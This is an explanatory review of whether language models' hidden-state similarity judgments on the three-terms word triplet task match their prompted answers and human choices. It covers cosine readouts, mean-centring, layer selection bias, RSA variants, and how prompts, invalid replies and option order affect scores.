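# Do human-like representations in language models predict human-like answers, and does model size matter?

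## The comparison and the word task behind it

To study how language models handle word meaning, researchers often compare them with people on simple similarity questions. One such question asks whether *rat* or *meow* is closer in meaning to *cat*. Most people choose *meow*. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compared the numbers that 17 language models compute internally for these words and found that *rat* was closer to *cat* in every model.

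A researcher can also type the question into a model and read the reply, which may not match the internal numbers. Linhardt and colleagues found that the smallest models agreed with people about as well as the largest ones when judged by their internal numbers, but far less well when judged by their answers. So it is unclear whether human-like numbers inside a model are a sign of human-like answers, and how the model's size affects that relationship.

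### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current models, each token passes through a series of layers (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). Each layer computes a new list of numbers for the token, called its hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the study, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, so a one-token word has 32 hidden states. Any reference to "the model's representation of *cat*" therefore has to specify a layer. For the cat example, Linhardt and colleagues used the layer of each model that agreed best with people over the whole test.

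A model's size usually means its number of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The models in the study have between 270 million and 9 billion parameters, which makes them small or mid-sized.

A base model is pretrained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. It continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with suitable responses, after which it usually follows the instructions in a prompt (the text a user types in). Linhardt and colleagues tested 17 base models and 15 instruction-tuned ones, but they put the written question only to the instruction-tuned ones. The *cat* result concerns the base models, so it can't be compared with replies from the same models.

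### The triplets and the people who judged them

The questions come from the three-terms-task dataset, a public collection from 2023. Each item is a triplet of an anchor word and two targets, and the task is to choose the target closer in meaning to the anchor. Choosing between two words avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's 7 may be another person's 5.

The collection holds 10,107 triplets built from 6,433 different words. To make each triplet, a program took an anchor word and drew the first target from the anchor's neighbours in an older model of word similarity. It drew the second target by a less direct rule, which is why the anchor *waterwheel* has the targets *watermill* and *fingerlike*. The procedure also left the collection unbalanced. Linhardt and colleagues note that the human choice is the first target in 70% of the triplets they used.

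The dataset's makers gathered human judgments for only 2,555 of its triplets, with at least 17 judgments for each. They recruited 1,322 raters, nearly all in the United States, through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, and told them to give the first answer that came to mind. In more than half of the judged triplets, 14 older word-similarity models had split fairly evenly between the two targets, so the set is not a random sample and leans towards questions that are hard for software.

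The majority vote counts as the human choice. Sixteen triplets ended in a tie, and Linhardt and colleagues dropped them, which leaves 2,539. An agreement score records how one-sided each vote was:

agreement = |votes for target 1 − votes for target 2| / all votes

For the anchor *abacus*, 22 of 24 raters preferred *calculator* to *chopstick*, so the agreement is (22 − 2)/24, or 0.83. Agreement ranges from 0 for a tie to 1 for a unanimous vote.

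A model's choice accuracy is the share of triplets on which its choice matches the majority. The human reference level is 82%, the average rate at which a rater matches the majority. It is calculated from the agreement scores. If the agreement on a triplet is *a*, the share of raters who sided with the majority is (1 + *a*)/2. The dataset's makers report a mean agreement of 0.64 on a slightly smaller set of the triplets, which gives (1 + 0.64)/2 = 0.82.

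A model could score above 82%, and one that always chose the majority's word would score 100%. The raters also had a small advantage, because each rater's own vote counted toward the majority. If the public were evenly split on a triplet, 25 raters would still produce a majority by chance, averaging about 58% of the votes, but a new rater would match that majority only half the time. A model that scores 82% therefore matches the majority, if anything, slightly more often than a typical new rater would.

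Random guessing scores 50%. A rule that always named the first target in the file's original order would score 70%. The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms, a large table of human ratings of how strongly each word's meaning involves the senses and bodily action, reach 74%. Crude methods can therefore score in the low seventies. With 2,539 triplets, the standard error on a score near 80% is about 0.8 of a percentage point, so a one-point difference between models means very little.

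In asking which word is "closer in meaning", the dataset's makers deliberately did not distinguish between words that share features, such as *cup* and *mug*, and words that go together, such as *cup* and *coffee*. *Cat* and *rat* are the same kind of thing, and *cat* and *meow* go together, so both choices are defensible. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes choose by association where models more often choose by type. People also matched *dryer* with *lint*, for instance, while the models' hidden states favoured *dishwasher*. The researchers acknowledge that this suggestion rests on a handful of examples, which they chose to display because people agreed strongly and every base model chose the other word. Over the whole set, the base models' best layers match the majority on 59% to 82% of triplets, so *cat* is an extreme case.

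### Three relations that are easy to confuse

In the triplet task, a researcher can compare people's judgments with a model's hidden states by checking whether the target whose hidden state is more similar to the anchor's is also the one most people chose. This kind of agreement is called representational alignment. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines the term more broadly, as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Researchers can't read a person's internal representations directly, so they use similarity judgments as a proxy.

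Behavioural alignment measures how closely the model's written answers match people's judgments. The model receives the question much as a person would, and the researcher needs a rule for replies that name neither word.

Researchers can also leave people out and compare a model's hidden states with that same model's answers. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Associations to Activations* for eight instruction-tuned models and 5,000 nouns. They collected more than 17.5 million trials, used each model's answers to calculate how similar every pair of nouns was, and correlated those similarities with the ones in its hidden states. A model could do very well on this test and still be unlike any human, as long as the similarities in its answers matched those in its hidden states.

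Good scores on both human comparisons do not show how well a model's hidden states match its answers. Suppose the choices from the hidden states and the written answers each match the human majority on 80% of triplets. They could then agree with each other on as few as 60% of triplets, if their errors never coincide, or as many as 100%, if their errors always coincide. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68%.

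In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) report "representational alignment" for 77 models, but by the definitions above they measured behavioural alignment, because they worked from prompted answers. They asked each model 35,000 triplet questions about 128 everyday objects, fitted a 30-dimensional map of the objects to its answers, and measured how well that map matched one built from people's judgments. They used answers because there is no accepted method for deciding which part of which model to compare with people, and because giving models and people the same test seemed fairer.

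The label matters when comparing the findings on size. Studdiford and colleagues conclude that parameter count has limited influence on alignment. Linhardt and colleagues conclude the same about hidden states, but they found that alignment in the *answers* depends heavily on size. The two studies are therefore closer to conflicting than to confirming each other, although the shared term makes them appear to agree.

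### What "predicts" could mean

The claim that representational alignment predicts behavioural alignment is ambiguous too. It may mean that, across models, those whose hidden states match people better also give answers that match people better. The test is then a correlation across models, with one pair of scores per model. Such a correlation can appear without any direct link between the two measures, for example if instruction tuning raised both.

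The claim could also be about individual questions, meaning that when a model's hidden states place *rat* nearer to *cat*, the same model answers "rat". If this held, someone could use the hidden states to predict a particular answer. Testing it requires both the hidden-state choice and the model's answer for every triplet, because the same overall scores are consistent with a wide range of agreement between the two, as the 80% example shows.

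Linhardt and colleagues also raise the possibility that a model's answers never match people better than its hidden states do, suggesting that representational alignment may be an "approximate upper bound" on behavioural alignment. Such a bound can hold even if the two are not correlated. For example, ten models could all score 80% on their hidden states while their answers ranged from 45% to 80%. No model would exceed the bound, but the hidden-state score would be useless for picking out the models that answer well.

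Earlier research does not justify assuming any of these. Muttenthaler and colleagues list the effect of representational alignment on behaviour among the field's open problems, and caution that greater alignment does not always bring more human-like behaviour or better performance. One study they review found a U-shaped pattern, in which models with high or low alignment to people learned better from a few examples than models in between.

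### Why the difference matters

One worry is that a prompted test underrates the model. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that small models may contain more knowledge than a test of their written answers can extract. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give a starker case from logic. They showed a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each one followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, which earns exactly 50%. Yet a simple classifier, trained on the model's hidden states, told valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guesswork.)

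Most of the knowledge in the hidden states also reached the model's output scores. Before a model writes YES or NO, it computes a score for each word, and the difference between those two scores ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. The model still answered YES every time because its YES score was consistently too high. A model can therefore answer wrongly even when its output scores contain good information, and the poor answers of small models on the word task might have a similar explanation.

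The other practical issue is access. Many commercial models are closed, so outsiders can send them text and read the output but cannot see their weights or internal computations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes an intermediate "grey-box" level, at which outside evaluators get a limited view of output probabilities and hidden states.

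Schiekiera and colleagues give this as a practical reason to ask how much of a model's internal arrangement of words someone could reconstruct from its answers alone. If hidden states and answers are closely related, testers of closed models lose little by seeing only the answers. If they are not, testers can infer little about a closed model's hidden states from its answers, and a human-like pattern in the hidden states of a small open model is weak evidence about the answers its users will get.

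## Reading a similarity choice from hidden states

Turning a model's hidden states into a choice between two words requires a rule, called a readout. Linhardt and colleagues used a simple one that selects the target whose hidden state is closer in direction to the anchor's. They trained nothing on human judgments, and for this measure they did not give the model the question.

### From a word to a choice

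Linhardt and colleagues fed each word to the model on its own, adding a special start-of-text marker for models that expect one. For instruction-tuned models, they entered the word as the user's message and left the system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) empty.

A long word may span several tokens. For example, *waterwheel* might become *water* and *wheel*. These models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it. The researchers therefore kept the hidden states of the word's last token, because only those reflect the whole word.

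Linhardt and colleagues also looked inside each layer, which has two parts. An attention sub-block brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. They recorded the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so this gives 96 lists of numbers per word.

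At each of these 96 places, they averaged the lists for all the words in the test and subtracted the average from every word's list. They then compared the anchor with each target by cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 if the lists point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the cosine.

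The model's choice is the target with the higher cosine. The choice accuracy for that place in the model is the number of choices that match the human majority, divided by 2,539.

### Subtracting the mean

Centring the hidden states, which means subtracting their average, can reverse a similarity choice. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and the average over all the words in the test was (4, 2).

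| Word | Hidden state | Cosine with anchor | After centring | Cosine with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | (5, 3) | | (1, 1) | |
| Target A | (2.5, 1.5) | 1.000 | (−1.5, −0.5) | −0.89 |
| Target B | (6, 3) | 0.997 | (2, 1) | 0.95 |

Before centring, A has a slightly higher cosine with the anchor than B does, because A's numbers are exactly half the anchor's. But nearly every word's vector in this imaginary model points in roughly the same direction, so a cosine near 1 is weak evidence of similarity. Centring shows how each word differs from the average word. The anchor and B are above average on both numbers and A is below average on both, so after centring B has a much higher cosine with the anchor.

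Real hidden states can be just as lopsided. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) studied four older models, including GPT-2 and XLNet. In GPT-2's final layer, two randomly chosen tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.885. Most of this similarity came from a few "rogue" dimensions, often one to three of the 768 numbers in each hidden state. In one layer of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity between tokens.

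Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how far the model's word predictions shifted. The dimensions that dominated the cosine had much less influence on these predictions. A raw cosine can therefore largely reflect numbers that have little to do with a model's answers, so it may predict them poorly.

To correct this, they subtracted the mean of each dimension and then divided by its standard deviation, so that every dimension varies by the same amount. Linhardt and colleagues only subtracted the mean. This centring corrects a dimension that is large for every word, but not one that averages near zero and varies widely from word to word. It usually raised choice accuracy in their models, but only slightly, so the example above exaggerates its typical effect. Rescaling as well might have had a larger effect. It would be worth trying on the Qwen and Minitron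 base models, whose best layers reach only 59% to 67%, though it is only a guess that rogue dimensions cause those low scores.

### Words without a sentence

Feeding the model each word alone keeps the comparison simple, but people saw all three words of a triplet together. Someone who reads *jam* beside *blackberry* will think of the spread. The model processed *jam* without *blackberry* in its input, so one list of numbers had to represent the spread, traffic jams and paper jams.

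Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, measured how much context improves what can be predicted from a word's hidden states. They used linear probes (weighted sums of the hidden-state numbers, with weights learned from examples) to predict 58 properties of words in ten models. Most of the properties were human ratings, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is. They fed in each word in three ways: alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and in 50 ordinary sentences whose hidden states they averaged. They scored each probe by the share of variance it explained, minus its score on shuffled ratings. Context improved the prediction of all 58 properties, with a median gain of 0.112, and the 50-sentence average did best.

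Schiekiera and colleagues also used words in context, including an average over 50 sentences, and they averaged over the tokens of multi-token words instead of keeping only the last one. Neither study ran the three-terms task, so they don't show how much Linhardt and colleagues' scores would change, but they suggest that using isolated words underestimates the information in the hidden states.

Token position may also be a problem. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the rogue dimensions correlate strongly with a token's position in the text. In the base models, a one-token word sits at or near the start of the input, while the last token of a word split into four tokens comes three places later. Two words might then look alike partly because they split into the same number of tokens. Subtracting one overall average would not correct for this.

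The instruction-tuned models also received each word inside a chat format, while the base models did not, so any comparison between them mixes the effect of training with the effect of the surrounding text.

### Choosing a layer

Each layer gives its own choice, so accuracy can be measured separately at each of a model's dozens of layers. Linhardt and colleagues found that the pattern across layers depends on the model family. In base OpenELM-1.1B, accuracy rises fairly steadily until the last third of the network. In base Gemma2-2B, it has two separate peaks, which are much flatter after instruction tuning.

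Across all models, accuracy tended to rise until the later layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff found that peaks come in later layers for isolated words than for words in context, so feeding in words alone may partly explain this pattern. In their study, the final layer was never the best for any combination of model and property, which is a reason not to use it by default.

For each model, Linhardt and colleagues reported the best score among all the layers and sub-blocks. This is a sensible way to test whether *any* part of the model arranges words as people do, but it favours the hidden states, because their score is the highest of many, while the model's written answers come from the output alone. The researchers also used the human judgments to find the best layer, so the score is no longer entirely free of fitting.

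A rough calculation shows how much luck could raise the highest score. If all 96 readouts from Llama-3.1-8B had a true accuracy of 79%, each measured score would have a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 96 scores would average about 81%, or 2 points too high. For a model with half as many layers, the highest score would be about 1.8 points too high. Neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, so the real inflation is smaller.

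Luck of that size can't explain the gap of more than 30 points between hidden states and written answers in some of the smallest models, but it does weaken finer claims, such as that a base model scoring 82% has "reached" the human level of 82%. Linhardt and colleagues note that when the residual stream doesn't score highest, a single attention layer usually does, and attention layers had the most erratic scores. Luck probably contributes most to isolated peaks like these. A researcher could remove the problem by using half of the triplets to choose the layer and the other half to score it.

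Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied the same selection effect in comparisons between models. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. Gröger and colleagues showed that this maximum rises with the number of layers even when the representations are random noise, which makes deep models look more alike than shallow ones. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the items in one model so that they no longer matched the items in the other, and recomputed the maximum each time. They set the zero point of the corrected score at the level that only 5% of these maximums exceeded.

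The correction changed the findings on size. In comparisons of language models with vision models, a widely used measure of overall similarity, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), correlated with the language model's ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for a measure of shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction can erase a trend because the chance level also varies between models. In the LLaMA-1 family, correcting the maximum changed its correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, and they could predict this drop from features of each model taken separately. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the corrected trend kept its original direction.

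This dispute matters less for the triplet task, because a readout unrelated to meaning scores about 50% however many numbers the hidden state contains. Even the best of 96 such readouts would average only about 52.5%. Picking the highest-scoring of many good layers still inflates the result, because the top score is partly luck.

### Close calls

Choice accuracy counts a triplet that split people 13 to 12 the same as one on which everyone agreed, so Linhardt and colleagues also tested whether the hidden states reflect how divided people were. For each triplet, they took the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from the anchor to each target and divided the smaller distance by the larger. The ratio is near 1 when the two targets are almost equally close to the anchor and near 0 when one is far closer. In the centred example above, the distances are 0.05 for B and 1.89 for A, so the ratio is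 0.03 and the preference for B is very clear.

They called this ratio *c* and correlated 1 − *c* with the human agreement score *a*:

γ = correlation(*a*, 1 − *c*)

γ would be close to 1 if the hidden states showed clear preferences where people agreed and narrow ones where people were split. It stayed below 0.4, so the ratio accounts for less than 16% of the variation in human agreement. Larger models did no better. Some of the shortfall comes from the human data, because an agreement score based on 17 or 25 votes is too imprecise for any model to match perfectly.

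Accuracy and γ rose together, with a correlation of 0.95 in the instruction-tuned models and 0.93 in the base models. So the readouts that pick the most popular word more often are also somewhat better at telling easy triplets from contested ones. But a wide margin in the hidden states is still a poor sign that people would agree with each other, even in a model that picks the most popular word for 80% of triplets.

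### Comparing whole tables of similarities

The most common alternative to triplets is representational similarity analysis (RSA). A researcher measures how similar every pair of items in a set is in each of two systems, then correlates the two lists of similarities. A set of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so Schiekiera and colleagues' 5,000 nouns make about 12.5 million pairs, from which they sampled 500,000.

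RSA can show close agreement between a model and people even when they make different choices on a triplet. For example, the words *cat*, *rat*, *meow* and *truck* form six pairs. Suppose people rank *cat–meow* as the most similar pair, then *cat–rat*, then *rat–meow*, followed by the three pairs with *truck*. A model that swaps the first two pairs but otherwise matches this ranking has a rank correlation of 0.94 with people. But when the anchor is *cat* and the options are *rat* and *meow*, the model picks *rat* and people pick *meow*.

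The two measures also use different information. A triplet compares only two pairs that share a word, such as *cat–rat* and *cat–meow*. RSA also depends on whether *cat–rat* is a closer pair than *truck–tanker*, a comparison no triplet includes. Shi and colleagues formally order relations of this kind. If two systems rank all pairs identically, they must also agree on which items are closer to any given anchor, and hence on every triplet. The reverse doesn't hold, so a model could match people on every triplet and still fall short of a perfect RSA score.

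An overall RSA score can also hide where the agreement lies. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, introduced a version called neighbourhood-weighted RSA, which can concentrate on items that are close together. They first rank all pairs by distance in each model. Writing *u* for a pair's rank in one model, *v* for its rank in the other and *W* for the weight they give it, the score is a weighted correlation:

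NW-RSA = Σ *W*(*u* − *ū*)(*v* − *v̄*) / √[ Σ *W*(*u* − *ū*)² × Σ *W*(*v* − *v̄*)² ]

Here *ū* and *v̄* are the weighted average ranks, and each sum runs over all pairs. In the simplest version, *W* is 1 if either item is among the other's *k* nearest neighbours in either model, and 0 otherwise. When *k* is large enough to include every other item, the formula becomes ordinary RSA.

Wu and Khosla used it to compare 16 language models with one another on 10,000 sentences from the web. Agreement between models averaged about 0.10 within neighbourhoods of 50 sentences, about 0.31 within neighbourhoods of 2,000, and about 0.53 over all pairs. So the models broadly agreed on which sentences are far apart, but much less on the order of the close ones.

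Part of that drop may come from how the score is calculated. A correlation tends to shrink when the values cover a narrow range, and counting a pair whenever *either* model places it close brings in many pairs on which the two disagree. The formula doesn't force a drop, though. Wu and Khosla showed with artificial data that agreement can be perfect in small neighbourhoods and only 0.14 overall.

If something similar holds between models and people, the mix of triplets will affect the score. A rough map of meaning is enough to choose between *watermill* and *fingerlike* for *waterwheel*, but choosing between *rat* and *meow* for *cat* requires a finer one. A model could get most of its 80% from the easier kind. But Wu and Khosla studied whole sentences and didn't compare models with people, so their numbers don't apply directly here. Scoring easy and hard triplets separately would test this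 more directly.

They also found that models can agree without relying on meaning, since RSA between models was 0.31 on shuffled lists of made-up words. Similar spelling or similar tokens may be enough to make hidden states alike, and on some triplets that would be enough to produce the human answer. For instance, every base model matched the human majority on *lollipop*, where the targets were *lollypop* and *officer*.

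### Counting shared neurons

Cosine similarity combines all the numbers in a hidden state. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) looked instead for individual neurons that respond to a particular concept. A neuron is a single unit that produces one number. For *cat*, they collected 400 sentences about cats and 1,000 about other things, then used average precision to score how well each neuron's activity separated the two sets. The score is high when the sentences that activate the neuron most are about cats. A neuron that scores above a threshold counts as an "expert" on *cat*.

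The similarity of two concepts is then the number of expert neurons they share divided by the number that are experts for at least one of them. Fedzechkina and colleagues compared this measure with human similarity ratings for 1,000 word pairs, using three Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. Its correlation with the human ratings was 0.70 for the model with 70 million parameters, 0.77 for the one with 1 billion and 0.79 for the one with 12 billion. People's agreement with one another was 0.84. Cosine similarity between single-word hidden states at the final layer never had a correlation above 0.25 with the human ratings.

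The gap between 0.79 and 0.25 may overstate the neuron method's advantage over the cosine, because the two differed in several ways at once. The neuron method draws on 400 sentences per concept, while the cosine used single words, and Tikhomirova and Wulff found that context helps. The cosine also came from the final layer, which is rarely a good choice. A fairer comparison would use the centred cosine of words in context, taken at a well-chosen layer. The conference version of *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* also tests sentence embeddings, which did worse than the neurons too.

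How much model size appears to matter depends on the threshold. At the lowest setting, an average precision of 0.5, the 1-billion and 12-billion models were nearly equal and the smallest was only slightly behind. At stricter settings, the larger models pulled ahead. Fedzechkina and colleagues explain that small models have fewer expert neurons, so under a strict threshold many pairs of concepts share none and get a similarity of zero.

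### Fitting the readout to people

A researcher can also fit the readout to human data by multiplying the hidden states by a matrix of weights before taking their cosine. The weights are chosen to make the resulting similarities match people's choices as closely as possible. This usually raises the score a good deal, but the fitting may contribute so much to the score that it no longer indicates which model was most like people before the fitting.

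Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this with 20 vision models and 4.5 million human judgments, in each of which a person picked the odd one out of three pictures. Predictions improved as the weights were given more freedom. With the full table of weights, several models came close to the highest accuracy that the variation between people allows. No single model was significantly better than all the others.

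They then set up a test with a known right answer. After fitting all 20 models to the human data, they used one model's predictions to generate artificial judgments, with as much randomness as real people show. They refitted all 20 models to these judgments from scratch and checked which one best predicted new judgments about new pictures. The model that had generated the data should predict best.

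The model that had produced the artificial judgments often did not rank first. With a few thousand judgments, it ranked first less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. With 100,000 the rate was still below 50%, and even with 4.2 million it stayed below 80%. The errors were not random, since a version of OpenAI's CLIP repeatedly ranked first for data that other models had produced. Giving every model the same number of weights did not help. Restricting the weights made the true source easier to identify but made the predictions worse.

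Avitan and Golan worked with pictures, and the exact percentages depend on which models they included. Still, the word task has only 2,539 triplets, while a full table of weights for Llama-3.1-8B would have nearly 17 million entries (4,096 × 4,096). A readout fitted to so little data might well show that the hidden states contain some human-like information, but it would be a poor basis for ranking models. The plain cosine is safer for ranking, even if it misses information that a fitted readout would pick up.

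## Asking for the answer and scoring the reply

A prompted model can reply with any text, unlike a cosine readout, which always returns one of the two targets. Researchers therefore need both a prompt that gets the model to choose a target and a rule for converting its reply into a choice. Different prompts and rules can give the same model very different scores.

### One triplet from prompt to score

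Linhardt and colleagues adapted the question shown to the human raters. For the cat triplet, they asked the model whether *rat* or *meow* is closer in meaning to *cat*. They then told it to answer with exactly one word, either *rat* or *meow*, and not to answer with *cat* or write a full sentence. They added these instructions, which the raters had not seen, to reduce unusable replies.

They removed special characters from each reply and put it in lower case, so "Meow." becomes "meow", which matches one of the targets and counts as a choice. A reply that doesn't exactly match either target is invalid. "Meow is closer" is therefore invalid, even though any reader would know which word the model had picked. "Cat" is also invalid, because it names neither target.

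The two targets appeared in random order. Linhardt and colleagues ran the whole test with three random seeds (numbers that fix the shuffling) and averaged the scores.

### How invalid answers enter the score

Write *i* for the share of replies that are invalid and *v* for the accuracy among the valid ones. If invalid answers count as misses, then:

reported score = (1 − *i*) × *v*

The OpenELM results imply that invalid answers count as misses. All four instruction-tuned OpenELM models have an invalid share of 1.00 and a score of 0.00. If Linhardt and colleagues had excluded invalid answers, these models would have had no answers to score, and their scores in the table would be blank.

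Dividing the reported score by (1 − *i*) gives the accuracy on valid answers. This correction assumes that the model would have been right equally often on the questions where its answer was invalid. Adding *i* to the reported score avoids that assumption and gives the best case, in which the model would have been right on all of those questions.

| Model | Reported score | Invalid share | Accuracy on valid answers | Best case | Share of misses that were invalid |
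|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 2% |
| Minitron-4B | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 21% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 23% |
| OpenELM (all four) | 0.00 | 1.00 | unknown | 1.00 | 100% |

The correction adds about five points to Qwen-2.5-3B's score, which is more than most of the differences between models' hidden-state scores. It hardly changes the scores of Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, which nearly always reply in the right form but name the wrong word about half the time. Even in the best case, both score just under the 50% expected from random guessing.

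The OpenELM zeros don't show which words these models would choose, because they are compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%. The models' hidden states match people on 77% to 81% of triplets, so subtracting one score from the other would give a large representation–answer gap caused entirely by formatting. Linhardt and colleagues sensibly left OpenELM out of their plot of scores against model size.

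*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) similarly separates errors where a model fails to recognise that the question calls for one of the candidates from errors where it picks the wrong candidate. The first kind is a problem with format or instructions, and a better prompt may solve it. For Qwen-2.5-0.5B, 7% of the misses were invalid replies, so a better prompt could remove at most that 7%, unless the new wording also changed which word the model chose.

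Linhardt and colleagues also tested versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. These small reasoning models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers allowed them up to 2,000 tokens and scored only what came after the reasoning. On some triplets the models repeated the same reasoning until the tokens ran out, which left 22% of the smaller model's answers invalid and 7% of the larger one's. The larger model scored 0.80, or 0.86 after the correction. The corrected score is probably too high, since a model seems more likely to get stuck on a hard triplet than an easy one.

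### Changing the wording

Linhardt and colleagues compared three prompts to see how much the instructions mattered. The minimal prompt was only the question the human raters had seen. The partial prompt added the instruction to answer with exactly one of the two words. The full prompt, which they used for the main results, also told the model not to answer with the anchor or write a full sentence.

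Most models scored around zero on the minimal prompt. The shorter wording can't have erased what they had learned about word meaning, and Linhardt and colleagues attribute the low scores to replies that their matching rule could not accept. Chat models tend to answer an ordinary question with a sentence, which exact matching rejects. People received this same minimal wording, so it is awkward to give models and people the same test.

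The models rank in much the same order on the partial and full prompts, except for Phi-3.5-mini. It scores 0.78 on the full prompt, close to the best models, but does well only on that prompt. A study without the full prompt would have counted it among the failures. The full prompt adds two instructions, so the comparison doesn't show which one Phi-3.5-mini needed.

### Changing the order

Because the human choice is the first target in 70% of the triplets, Linhardt and colleagues tested the models with the targets in the file's original order and then in reverse. They also calculated a stricter score that credits a triplet only if the model gets it right both ways round. Some simple strategies would score as follows:

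| Strategy | Original order | Reversed order | Random order | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first option | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0% |
| Always name the second option | 30% | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always name the human choice | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the options in their original order, a model that always picked the first one would score 0.70, the same as Gemma2-2B and Qwen-2.5-3B scored with shuffled options. Shuffling removes this advantage, but a model that always picks the same position still scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random. The two strategies differ in every other column.

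Many models will fall somewhere in between. Suppose a model names the first option on a share *p* of triplets regardless of meaning. On the rest it gives the same answer in either order and is right with probability *q*. Its scores are then:

original order = 0.7*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

reversed order = 0.3*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*

The difference is 0.4*p*, so a gap of 20 points between the two orders would mean that the model chose by position on half of the triplets. If it was right on 80% of the other half, it would score 75% in the original order, 55% in reverse and 65% with random order. The random-order score alone would make the model's judgment of meaning look mediocre, even though that judgment is good on the half of the triplets where the model uses it.

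Linhardt and colleagues found a large order effect only in the smaller Qwen models. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a much stronger effect in small models that had to answer A, B, C or D. They picked the letter shown first about 95% of the time, whatever the options were. Neither worked examples in the prompt nor asking for step-by-step reasoning helped.

That study corrected for this by combining the two orders before making the choice. For a triplet, a researcher would record the log-probability of *rat* and of *meow* in both orders and add the two values for each word. If being listed first adds a fixed bonus to a word's log-probability, each word gets the bonus once, so it cancels. Shuffling leaves the bonus in each answer and only balances the resulting errors. A model with a weak preference for *meow* and a strong preference for the first position would get 50% on such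 triplets after shuffling, whereas summing the scores would give *meow* every time.

Larger models seem less sensitive to such changes. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten open models predict how individual Americans and Germans had answered political survey questions. They reversed the order of the answer options and replaced their full wording with letters, then measured how consistent each model's predictions stayed, from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). When they restricted the output to valid options, consistency averaged 0.18 for models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, 0.49 for those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.74 for those with 32 to 70 billion. Predicting a stranger's survey answers is harder than comparing words, so these scores may not carry over to triplets.

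### Scoring probabilities instead of text

A researcher can check which option has the higher probability of coming next, instead of scoring the written reply. This always yields a choice. It would give the OpenELM models a real score and would also work for base models.

But the two methods can give very different scores for the same model. On a set of cybersecurity questions in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), Gemma-4 got 86.6% from its option probabilities and 45.7% from its written answers, while Qwen3.6 got 59.2% from probabilities and 85.9% from written answers. So neither method always gives the higher score, and no fixed adjustment would convert one kind of score into the other.

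A model's score also depends on the position at which the researcher reads the probabilities. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports four scores for one model on the same sample of MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions. Three set-ups gave between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. It used the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of a chat reply, where the model did not reliably put its answer letter.

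Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, examined one such failure. They showed models a multiple-choice question that included an instruction to answer A, B, C or D, then asked how many readers out of 100 would get it right. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 trials, Qwen3-4B would have replied with a letter instead. The five numbers together typically had a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, but the scoring method rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, which produced a normal-looking forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance.

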